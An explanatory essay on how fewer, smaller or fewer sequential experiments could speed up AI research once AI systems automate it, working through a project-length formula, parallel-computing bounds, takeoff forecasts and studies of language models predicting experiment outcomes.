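# Fewer, smaller or fewer sequential experiments as ways to speed up AI research

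## Why experiments may limit the speed of AI research

In machine learning, a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The learned program, or model, stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by passing large quantities of data through it while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters. Much of the research in the field is a search for better training methods. Researchers mostly find out whether a new method is better by trying it, and each experiment occupies specialised chips for hours, days or weeks. Chips are expensive and every laboratory has a limited number, so experiments may set the pace of AI research even where researchers are plentiful.

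### From idea to result

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories to describe their work, and their accounts fit a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. One of them had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others, and sparse versions save computing by skipping most of the pairs. Such a project starts with an idea about which pairs the model can do without. The researcher writes the code and tries it in a small model, where a mistake wastes little computing. If the small model still performs well, she trains a larger one, because a change that works in a small model can fail in a larger one. Then she compares the result with the unmodified model, works out why the two differ, and repeats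 the process with a better idea.

Each research cycle uses chips, hours and staff time. Compute, the computing power that a run uses, is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. A run on 64 GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip) for three days uses 192 GPU-days, the same as a run on 192 GPUs for one day. Staff time goes mainly into engineering. Owen's interviewees thought planning and forming hypotheses were vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took up much of their working time, even for the senior ones.

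Two Chinese AI developers spent more on compute for research and development than on staff, according to figures that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, took from their stock market listing documents. MiniMax spent $142 million on this compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

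Researchers have no equations that predict how a large neural network will behave as reliably as an engineer's equations predict whether a bridge will hold. Training adjusts billions of parameters together, so a change to one part of the network alters what the other parts learn. Small tests can also mislead. One of Owen's interviewees said that some methods had never worked on small models but now work at very large scale. Researchers do have some predictive rules. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from runs that had used less than a thousandth of the compute. But these rules are curves that researchers fitted to earlier experiments, and a new kind of model may need new curves.

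### How laboratories divide their compute

AI developers use their chips for research, for training the models they release, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. The clearest recent figures on how much goes to users come from the stock market prospectus that Anthropic made public in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute is the company's largest operating expense. Anthropic told investors that its ability to develop models depends on "enormous and increasing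 quantities of specialized compute".

Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $5.93 billion paid for experiments. The best evidence is an estimate based on older data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, started from each company's total spending on research compute and estimated the cost of the final training runs for its released models.

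| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides experiments in the strict sense, the remainder pays for generating synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never release. The estimates also have wide error bars. Leaving out the Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The shares measure money rather than calculations performed. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final training run does, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and people stop to debug, so some of the research spending pays for idle time. Even allowing for all this, the three companies spent most of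 their research compute on something other than the models they put on sale.

AI laboratories test algorithms before a large training run because a failed run is very costly. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said that before a long run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Checking is also expensive, because testing whether an algorithm still works at large scale requires a large run. Epoch AI gives this as one reason most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments.

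OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be modest. But AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chip as the experiments, so with a fixed stock of chips, using more for these systems leaves fewer for experiments.

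### More researchers, same chips

Suppose AI systems could do every step of research, from choosing the question to interpreting the result. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need a lot of compute for each useful thought, which would make the effective workforce smaller at first. Even so, research labour would soon exceed what human laboratories can hire. How much would AI progress speed up if labour of that scale and higher quality had to work with a fixed stock of chips?

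A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips because AI keeps improving AI software. Forecasters assume a fixed stock because new chips need factories and power stations, which take time to build, while better software could in principle arrive as fast as somebody thinks of it and tests it. In practice, companies can keep adding compute, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

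Forethought illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and the doubling after that takes 18 papers and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months in total, although physical limits would stop it earlier. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

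A takeoff model is a fuller version of the same exercise that estimates how fast AI progresses once AI does the research. Tom Davidson published an early one in 2023. In a rough calibration of a more recent one, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what models can do, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9% and think it has been rising, but they stress how uncertain the inputs are.

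Sceptics object that real AI papers require experiments, whereas the imaginary researchers in Forethought's story need chips only to run on. If a laboratory's chips already run experiments around the clock, a thousand extra researchers with good ideas only lengthen the queue. The software progress of the past decade does not settle the matter, because compute was growing quickly at the same time, and some of the progress that looks like the work of clever researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. Forethought also worries that each new scale of hardware may have opened up a fresh supply of easy discoveries, which a fixed stock of hardware would not do.

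How much experiments might limit the speed of AI research depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute. Takeoff models often express this with the CES function, which combines two inputs with an adjustable degree of substitution. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate that degree from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

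The reply to the sceptics is that better researchers get more out of each unit of compute, and Forethought lists several ways they could do so. Large numbers of AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts and test the most promising ideas first, which requires research taste (skill at choosing and designing experiments). They could analyse every result in depth and stop a run once they have the important result. They could run small experiments and extrapolate to large systems, or work on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips could run more experiments each year.

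Allowing for fixed hardware roughly halves Forethought's estimate of the returns to AI research. Forethought measures these returns by the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and a value above 1 means that progress accelerates. Its best guess was about 1 to 4 before the adjustment and about 0.5 to 2 afterwards. The first range is mostly above 1, while the second includes values on both sides of it. The adjustment is a single judgement covering every way in which a shortage of experiments might slow research.

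### Three claims inside the reply

"More from each unit of compute" can mean three different things, and they save different resources.

One way to speed up AI research is to run fewer experiments. Researchers with good judgement can skip runs whose results they can predict, just as an experienced doctor orders one blood test where a junior colleague orders five. They can also avoid repeating runs by catching bugs beforehand. But if nobody can predict which of five ideas will work, researchers still have to test them.

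One way to speed up AI research is to run smaller experiments, for example by extrapolating from small models or stopping runs early. The risk is that the results may not hold for larger models or longer runs. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given experiment. They help less if the experiments that matter must use a fixed share, perhaps 1%, of the compute of the largest current training run, because those experiments grow whenever the largest run does. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute.

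Another way to speed up AI research is to run fewer experiments in sequence, where each one waits for the result of the last. A gardener who tries one variety of tomato each summer needs ten years to compare ten. If she plants all ten in the same spring, she has her answer by autumn, but she needs room for all of them at once. Similarly, running AI experiments in parallel saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the total compute used, and it is only possible when the design of one run does not depend on the result of another.

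Forethought identifies the months it takes to train each new generation of models as a separate obstacle, and suggests using part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, developers could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. That would shorten each wait without changing the number of waits.

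Readers who distinguish between savings from fewer, smaller and fewer sequential experiments can ask which one a forecast of "ten times the research per chip" refers to, how far that saving can go, and where it belongs in a takeoff model. The same questions help with published figures, where one number often covers savings that cannot be added together. For example, suppose AI researchers needed only a tenth as many experiments for each discovery. If the experiments they dropped would have run in parallel on chips the laboratory had free, the discovery would arrive no sooner.

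## Separating number, size and sequential rounds

Researchers have to wait for free chips and for runs to finish, and they need time to interpret the results. A short formula shows which of these delays a given saving shortens.

### How long a project takes

Suppose a team expects to need 600 runs to find a better way to train language models. Each run uses 10 GPUs for a day, and the team has 100 GPUs. It cannot plan all the runs in advance, because what it tries next depends on what it has learned so far, so it works in 20 rounds of 30 runs. After each round, it spends a day studying the results, choosing the next 30 runs and writing the code for them.

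One round needs 300 GPU-days, which 100 GPUs supply in three days. With the day of analysis and coding, a round lasts four days, so the project lasts 80. The general version of this calculation is:

T = R × (h + max(t, N·c / (R·P)))

- T is the length of the project in days (80 here).
- R is the number of sequential rounds, each of which has to wait for the results of the one before (20).
- h is the round overhead, the time between rounds that goes on analysis, design and coding (1 day).
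- t is the run length, the time one run takes from start to finish (1 day).
- N is the number of experiments (600).
- c is the size of one experiment, in GPU-days (10).
- P is the number of GPUs the project can use (100).

N·c is the compute the whole project needs. Dividing it by R gives the compute for one round, and dividing that by P gives the days the GPUs need to supply it. The max takes the larger of the two numbers in its brackets because a round cannot end before its runs do. With 1,000 GPUs, the team could launch all 30 runs of a round at once, and dividing the round's 300 GPU-days by 1,000 GPUs gives 0.3 days. But each run would still take a day, so the round would too, and 700 GPUs would be idle.

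Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. Training consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. He argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. But a team can often shorten a run somewhat by spreading it over more GPUs, which leaves c unchanged. The gain shrinks as the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data.

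Multiplying out the brackets makes the waits easier to compare:

T = R·h + max(R·t, N·c / P)

In the example, the overhead, R·h, is 20 days. The compute time, N·c/P, is 60 days, because 100 GPUs have 6,000 GPU-days of work to do. R·t is 20 days, the time that 20 rounds of runs would take with unlimited GPUs. The total time is the overhead plus the larger of the other two. When the compute time is larger, compute binds, meaning that it limits the team's speed. When R·t is larger, run length binds.

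The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that runs pack evenly onto the GPUs. If a round had 11 runs instead of 30, the formula would give 1.1 days for them. In reality, ten runs would fill the 100 GPUs and the eleventh would have to wait for one of them to end, so the runs would take two days.

The formula also treats all rounds as equal, but real projects usually start with many small runs and end with a few large ones. In that case, one can apply the formula to each stage and add the results.

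The formula also assumes that rounds don't overlap. The team waits for all 30 runs to finish, thinks, then launches the next 30, so its GPUs are idle for 20 of the 80 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that companies avoid much of this idle time by lending the GPUs to another team. This saves the company compute but doesn't shorten the project.

AI agents can remove some of the waiting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta that gives each of eight workers its own GPU. As soon as a worker finishes, a coordinating program gives it a new task based on the best solutions so far, without waiting for the slowest worker. The formula overestimates how long a system like this would take. Perfect overlap could cut the example project from 80 days to 60, but no further, because the work takes 100 GPUs 60 days.

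### Work and depth

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they began to split calculations among many processors. In *Monte Carlo methods for massively parallel computers*, Weigel (2017) draws a calculation as a set of tasks, with an arrow wherever one task needs another's result. The work is the total computing in all the tasks. The depth, which Weigel calls the span, is the length of the longest chain of tasks that must run one after another. His example has 17 equally long tasks and a span of 6, so even a thousand processors would need six steps.

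In a research project, the tasks are the runs and the analysis between them. The example has 6,000 GPU-days of work and a depth of R × (h + t) = 40 days. The work takes at least 60 days on 100 GPUs, and the depth means the project would take at least 40 days with any number of GPUs.

There is also a maximum, which computer scientists call Brent's theorem, after Richard Brent's 1974 paper *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. *Parallel Work Inflation, Memory Effects, and their Empirical Analysis* (2017) gives it in this form, where T₁ is the work, T∞ the depth and T_P the time on P processors:

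T_P ≤ T₁/P + T∞

The theorem holds if no processor stays idle while a task is ready to start. All the processors can be busy at once for no longer than the work divided by P. Whenever some are idle, every task that could start is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. That can go on for no longer than the depth. Each run in the example takes 10 GPUs, so the 100 GPUs count as ten processors, and the project takes at most 60 + 40 = 100 days.

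These bounds are useful when nobody knows how a project divides into rounds, because they need only the total compute, the longest chain and the number of GPUs. They also hold for runs of unequal length. The maximum is never more than twice the larger of the two minimums. For the example, the bounds give a range of 60 to 100 days, and the formula gives 80.

Weigel also explains Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much adding processors can speed up a calculation. If 10% of the calculation has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. In the example, unlimited GPUs would only halve the project's length, from 80 days to 40.

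Time is therefore a separate resource from compute. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares hypothetical AI companies with the same cumulative compute but different amounts of time to use it. Suppose one company has 100 GPUs for 80 days and another has 1,000 GPUs for eight days, so both have 8,000 GPU-days. The first can finish all 20 rounds of the example project, but the second needs two days per round, one for the runs and one for the overhead, so it can complete only four.

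We can check the formula against a project by the developers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for launching computing jobs. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs for about eight hours and told it to improve the training program of a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute run on one GPU, plus about a minute for set-up and planning. The agent submitted about 910 runs, mostly in waves of 10 to 13, and about 700 of them gave valid results.

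If every wave took six minutes, the agent could run 80 waves in eight hours. Its 910 runs would then average about 11 per wave, which fits the reported wave size. The agent had enough GPUs for 16 runs per wave, so run length seems to have limited its speed, and a few more GPUs would not have helped unless it had also planned larger waves.

SkyPilot estimates that the agent would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same result on one GPU, nine times as long. Running 700 six-minute experiments one after another would take roughly that long, so the comparison seems to keep the number of experiments the same and reduce the rounds from about 700 to about 80. But the 72 hours come from a simulation, and SkyPilot has an interest in showing that its tool is useful. An agent with one GPU might also have chosen different experiments. SkyPilot suggests that such an agent might have tried one wider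 model, seen no improvement and moved on, whereas the parallel agent tested six widths in one wave and saw the trend.

### What a tenfold saving is worth

The table shows what happens to the example project when the team cuts one or more quantities to a tenth. The last column is the overhead plus the larger of the two columns before it.

| Cut to a tenth | Overhead (R·h) | Run length over all rounds (R·t) | Compute time (N·c/P) | Project length |
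|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 days |
| Number | 20 | 20 | 6 | 40 days |
| Size, with fewer GPUs per run | 20 | 20 | 6 | 40 days |
| Size, with shorter runs | 20 | 2 | 6 | 26 days |
| Rounds | 2 | 2 | 60 | 62 days |
| Number and size (fewer GPUs) | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 40 days |
| Number and rounds | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 days |
| Number, size (fewer GPUs) and rounds | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 days |

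Running a tenth as many experiments has the same effect as running each on a tenth of the GPUs, because N and c enter the formula only as a product. Either cut speeds up the project only while compute is the bottleneck. At 600 runs, the compute time is three times R·t, so cutting to 200 runs brings the project down to 40 days, and cutting further to 60 doesn't make it any faster. The further cut does free 1,400 GPU-days for other work, so it may still be worth making.

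Shorter runs help more than runs on fewer GPUs, although both use the same amount of compute. When every run takes a tenth of a day, the GPUs have less work and each round can end sooner. Overhead then accounts for 20 of the 26 days that remain.

Cutting the rounds alone saves only 18 days, which is the overhead of the 18 rounds dropped. The team now launches 300 runs at a time, and its GPUs still need 60 days to get through them. But if the team has already cut the number of runs to 60, the same cut in rounds shortens the project from 40 days to 8. So the time saved by cutting rounds depends on whether the laboratory has the spare compute to run more experiments at once.

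So one cannot simply multiply the separate speedups. In the example, cutting the number or the size of experiments each makes the project twice as fast, but doing both also makes it only twice as fast, not four times. Cutting the rounds alone makes it 1.3 times as fast, so multiplying would predict a speedup of 2.6 from cutting both number and rounds, but the actual speedup is ten. Multiplying works if each saving shortens the whole project by the same factor regardless of the other savings. That is roughly true of number and size in a project that spends nearly all its time waiting for GPUs, until run length or overhead becomes the limit.

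Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply such factors to estimate how much AI research would speed up with AI systems that code as well as the best human engineers, but far faster and more cheaply. They guess a factor of 1.2 to 2 each for running smaller experiments and wasting less compute, and 1.1 to 1.5 for testing more in each experiment. With two further factors, they get a central estimate of 5.8 but settle on 5. They call this a guess and say the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Part of the uncertainty is that each factor could be larger or smaller once the others are in place.

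### How to sort a saving

To find out which quantity a saving changes, it helps to compare the same project before and after and ask the following questions.

1. Did the project get more GPUs? If so, P went up, and the gain came from extra compute.
2. How many runs did the team launch? This is N.
3. How many GPUs did the average run use, and for how long? This gives c. The longest run in each round gives t, which can stay the same when c falls.
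4. How many times did the team have to see results before it could design the next runs? This is R.
5. How long did it take from the last result of one round to the first launch of the next? This is h.

Many savings change two quantities, and some reduce one while increasing another.

| Saving | Main effect | Possible second effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Smaller size (c), because the average run is shorter | Shorter run length (t), but only if the longest run in the round also stops early |
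| Bug checks before launch | Lower number (N), because fewer runs need repeating | Fewer rounds (R), if later runs would have waited for the repeat |
| Testing several changes in one run | Lower number (N) | Fewer rounds (R), if the team used to test the changes in turn |
| Better choice of ideas | Lower number (N) | Fewer rounds (R), if the team avoids a dead end that would have lasted several rounds |
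| Smaller test models | Smaller size (c), through fewer GPUs, shorter runs or both | Higher number (N), and sometimes more rounds (R), if results need confirming in a larger model |
| More efficient training code | Smaller size (c) | Shorter run length (t), if each run keeps the same number of GPUs |
| Faster coding | Shorter overhead (h) | None directly |
| Running rival branches at once | Fewer rounds (R) | Higher number (N), because the team also runs branches it will abandon |

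Early stopping shows why we should ask about the size and length of runs separately. Suppose the team stops 27 of the 30 runs in each round after an hour, because they are clearly doing badly, and lets the other three finish. (Successive halving does this systematically, stopping the weakest runs in stages.) Over the whole project, compute falls from 6,000 GPU-days to 825. But the three remaining runs in each round still take a day, so the project takes about 40 days, the same as if the team had used fewer GPUs per run. To get close to 26 days, the team would have to shorten the successful runs too.

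Testing several changes at once can mean putting them into a single run, which reduces N. It can also mean launching many runs together, as SkyPilot's agent did when it tried several values of one setting with several values of another. A grid of three values by four takes 12 runs, so N doesn't fall and may well rise, but the agent learns from all 12 in one round.

Running experiments in parallel doesn't always require extra runs. The agent's six model widths did not depend on one another, so testing them together replaced six rounds with one and used no more compute than testing them in turn. Weigel gives similar advice to programmers, who often write independent tasks one after another. If the next experiment does depend on the last result, the team can still start it early, but it has to prepare for each result it thinks possible and gives up the chance to learn from each result before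 choosing the next experiment. In a test by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, eight workers that never shared results ended up no better than a single worker that built on its own results.

### Common sorting errors

Faster thinking shortens each round without reducing the number of rounds, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. An AI system that analyses results and writes code ten times as fast reduces h, but R stays the same because the next experiment still depends on the last result. In the example project, cutting the overhead to a tenth of a day and cutting the rounds to two both bring the length to 62 days. The effects differ once compute no longer limits the project's speed. With 60 runs instead of 600, the project takes 22 days with faster thinking and 8 with fewer rounds, since even instant thinking would leave 20 one-day runs in a row. Better thinking can reduce the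 number of rounds if the researcher predicts a result well enough to skip the wait, but then the evidence should show that she needed fewer rounds.

Giving one project more GPUs can also be mistaken for reducing the compute its experiments need. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list includes a factor of 1.5 to 3 for flexible prioritisation, in which a company temporarily gives most of its GPUs to its most important project. They think that giving a project all the GPUs instead of 20% would make it only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the GPUs would be mostly idle while people wrote code. With very fast AI coders, the project might be about five times as fast.

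The example project supports the direction of that argument. With 500 GPUs instead of 100, it takes 40 days instead of 80. Without the overhead, it would take 20 days instead of 60. That speedup is threefold rather than fivefold because each round still has to wait a day for its runs. The project would get the full fivefold speedup only if its runs took 0.6 days or less for the same compute. The company's total compute is unchanged, so its other projects have to wait.

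Some errors come from counting one saving twice. When the team stops 540 of its 600 runs early, it uses about a seventh of the compute needed to finish them all. One could describe this as running a tenth as many experiments, since 60 finished, or as shrinking the average run to about a seventh of its former size. Each description is reasonable, but multiplying them gives a saving of about 70 times instead of seven.

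The word "bug" can lead to the same mistake. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies discussed what would happen if AI labour became abundant. They pointed out that "bug" can mean an error in the code or an experiment that asks the wrong question. Avoiding the second kind of bug means choosing better ideas, so a forecast with separate factors for bug-free experiments and better ideas may count the same avoided runs twice.

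Another error is to treat all runs as equally large. Forethought's interviewees said that large experiments don't lose much time to bugs, because researchers usually try them at a smaller scale first. So bug checks mostly save small runs. Suppose that 400 of the example's 600 runs use 5 GPUs for a day and the other 200 use 20 GPUs for a day, for the same total of 6,000 GPU-days. If the team no longer needs the 400 small runs, it runs a third as many experiments but still uses two-thirds of the compute. The project then takes 60 days, rather than the 40 estimated by multiplying the new number of runs by the old average size.

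Small runs may also be slow mostly because of coding rather than compute. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits these runs. If so, making them even smaller would save little time, and faster coding would help more.

Finally, a speedup may apply to only part of a project. For most of the factors Forethought asked about, a twofold speedup meant that the experiments took half as long, not necessarily the whole project. If the example's 60 days of running experiments fell to 30, the 20 days of overhead would remain, so the project would take 50 days instead of 80, making it 1.6 times as fast.

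## Estimating how many experiments could be avoided

The example project uses 600 runs to find a better training method. A better researcher might need fewer because she picks better ideas, launches fewer runs that fail, repeats runs only as often as needed to tell real effects from noise, or tests several changes in one run. Each reduction has a limit, and simple statistics are enough to work out most of these limits.

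### Choosing which ideas to test

Suppose a researcher has 16 ideas and enough compute to test one. The payoff of an idea is the improvement it would bring, which she doesn't know. If she picks at random, she can expect the average payoff. If she predicts every payoff and tests the idea with the highest prediction, she can expect more, depending on how closely her predictions follow the true payoffs. The correlation r measures this, from 0 for worthless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Her expected gain over a random pick is:

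gain = r × E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the payoffs, which is the typical distance between an idea's payoff and the average. E(n) is how far the best of n ideas lies above the average, in standard deviations. The idea that looks best usually looks better than it is, and only a fraction r of its apparent lead over the average is real.

We can convert this gain into avoided experiments by asking how many randomly chosen ideas someone would have to test to find one equally good. The table assumes normally distributed payoffs in every column but the last. All gains are in standard deviations above the average idea.

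| Ideas to choose from | Best idea | Gain from one chosen run, r = 0.7 | Random runs for the same gain | Best idea, heavy-tailed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | about 2 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | about 6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | about 16 | 5.5 |

If predictions correlate with actual results at r = 0.7, running only the idea predicted to do best out of 100 gives, on average, about as good a result as the best of 16 random runs. With perfect predictions, it would match the best of all 100.

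Each additional idea helps less as the list grows. Going from 3 ideas to 16 improves the best one by 0.92 standard deviations, while adding another 84 improves it by only 0.74. In a normal distribution, about one idea in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, one in 740 is at least three above and one in 32,000 is at least four above. The best of a million ideas is about twice as far above average as the best of 100.

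The value of research ideas may not follow a bell curve, though. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, the distribution has a heavy tail. The last column uses as an example a Pareto distribution in which the share of ideas above a given level falls eightfold whenever that level doubles. The best of three ideas is then slightly worse than in the normal case, but the best of 100 is more than twice as good, and longer lists continue to help. The formula with r no longer holds when tails are heavy. Skipping runs is also riskier, because a researcher who judges ordinary ideas well can still miss the rare one that matters most.

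### How well language models predict results

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured r for five large language models (LLMs). They started from working solutions to eight old contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to these solutions. All five then predicted the new scores from the code, the old score and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, explaining 49% of the variance in the results of the 269 usable changes, a correlation of 0.7. GPT-6 Astra reached a correlation of about 0.62 and the weakest model, Kimi K3, about 0.36.

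The r of 0.7 might not carry over to real research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a wide range of results. Ranking ideas that someone thought promising is probably harder. On the other hand, they ran each change only once, so part of each result was luck that no model could have predicted. Every run took less than 15 minutes, and r may be quite different for large training runs. Most changes barely moved the score, but some moved it by more than three standard deviations, so the distribution looks more heavy-tailed than normal.

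They also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because predicted changes were smaller than actual ones. When the actual change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But an unsure forecaster should predict values closer to the average. By my arithmetic, a well-calibrated forecaster who explained 49% of the variance would have predicted about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

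Language models predict the results of experiments much better when they have records of past ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Amazon, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of changes in a setting, with and without records of other experiments from that setting. Across five settings, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with them. Two standard statistical methods given the same records averaged about 0.56 (nearest neighbours, which bases its prediction on the most similar past experiments) and 0.60 (ridge regression, which adds up an estimated effect for each feature of a change). More reasoning helped much less than records. In one setting, increasing the model's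 reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether better predictions lead to better discoveries. In each of eight rounds, they gave the model 16 new changes to the training of a small language model, and it picked three to test from these and any left over from earlier rounds. After 24 picks, the best change found was 15.8% better when the model started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% better when it started with 244 records from four other settings. They repeated the exercise five times and looked up the test results in a store of finished experiments.

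These figures describe a better result from the same number of runs, so we have to convert them to estimate how many runs the records could save. If payoffs were normally distributed with a mean of zero and the alternative were random testing, beating the best of 24 runs by 15.8% would take about 50 runs, which suggests a saving of about half. However, producing the 244 records took about ten times as many runs as the 24 picks, so they save experiments only if a laboratory already has them from earlier work. A laboratory that runs fewer experiments also collects fewer records to learn from.

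Predictions cost much less than experiments. Wang and colleagues put the cost of judging 16 ideas at about $6, against about $127 for a typical experiment. Smaller models trained for the task could be cheaper still. The one in *MLE-World* (2026) used at most a thirteenth of the GPU time that the general models in the comparison needed. The low cost of predictions lets a researcher consider more ideas, but the table above shows that under a normal distribution, extra ideas add little once the list runs to hundreds.

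Random variation between runs limits how accurately anyone can predict an experiment's score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares how well AI models and human experts direct experiments, tested models on predicting the scores of 1,173 experiments. Guessing that each experiment would score the same as the one before gave an average error of 0.61 on the benchmark's scale. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

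A good researcher also proposes better ideas. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026), two AI agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 runs, the agents' best model scored 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for random combinations of the same building blocks. The random search reached 0.975 after 100 runs, and a curve fitted to its 172 results levels off at 0.976, so more random runs might never have caught up. The agents also improved slowly after their first 50 runs, reaching only 0.990 after 500.

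But Li also shuffled the order of the agents' own experiments, and the shuffled order reached 0.988 after 50 runs, slightly ahead of the order the agents chose. The agents' advantage therefore seems to have come from the ideas on their list, and there is no sign that they tested the best ones first. The evidence is weak because it covers one task and because the paper gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

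### Runs that end in rejection

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports acceptance rates for changes that AI agents proposed to a Meta model, which ranks search suggestions on one of the company's platforms. The product receives over a billion requests a day. An agent proposes a change, trains the modified model and keeps the change if the model's predictions improve by more than a set threshold. The first version of the system ran 64 experiments and kept 10 changes. The second ran 1,097 and kept 325. Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, because the second version also had a different objective and tested about seven changes at a time instead of one.

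An agent with perfect foresight and the same ideas would have skipped every rejected run, reducing the number of runs by a factor of at most 6.4 in the first campaign and 3.4 in the second. This maximum reduction falls as the acceptance rate rises, so a team that already chooses well has less to gain from choosing better. Avoiding rejected runs and picking better ideas are the same saving, so a forecast shouldn't count both.

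These ceilings rest on the assumption that every accepted run was necessary, which is probably false. In the second campaign, a change had to reduce the model's error by at least 0.0005 to be accepted, so the 325 accepted changes would have reduced it by at least 0.16 if they had all kept their full effect. The actual reduction was 0.0224. The ten largest gains in the final model add up to slightly more than that, 0.0227, because some of the other changes increased the error. A team that knew those ten changes in advance might have needed far fewer than 325 runs, but this is uncertain because each gain depended on the changes already in place.

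Rejected runs also produce information. The agents kept a list of failed changes and how much each had hurt, and they read it before proposing anything new. In the first version, after eight failed attempts in a row to tune the optimiser (the rule that updates a model's parameters), an engineer told the agent to work on the model's architecture instead. If the team had skipped those eight runs, it might have spent the next eight tuning the optimiser.

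Avoiding crashes saves less compute than their number suggests. Besides its 1,252 completed runs, which include repeats of the unchanged model, the second campaign had 2,798 attempts that failed or needed a retry, mostly because of infrastructure errors. These attempts took about 600 job-hours, against about 5,000 for the completed runs. Avoiding all of them would have cut the number of launches to less than a third but the compute by only about 11%.

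### Chance and repeated runs

Two training runs of the same model give different scores if they start from different random numbers. In one setting, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics 21 times with the same method, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points. A change that seems to add half a point to accuracy may therefore have had no effect.

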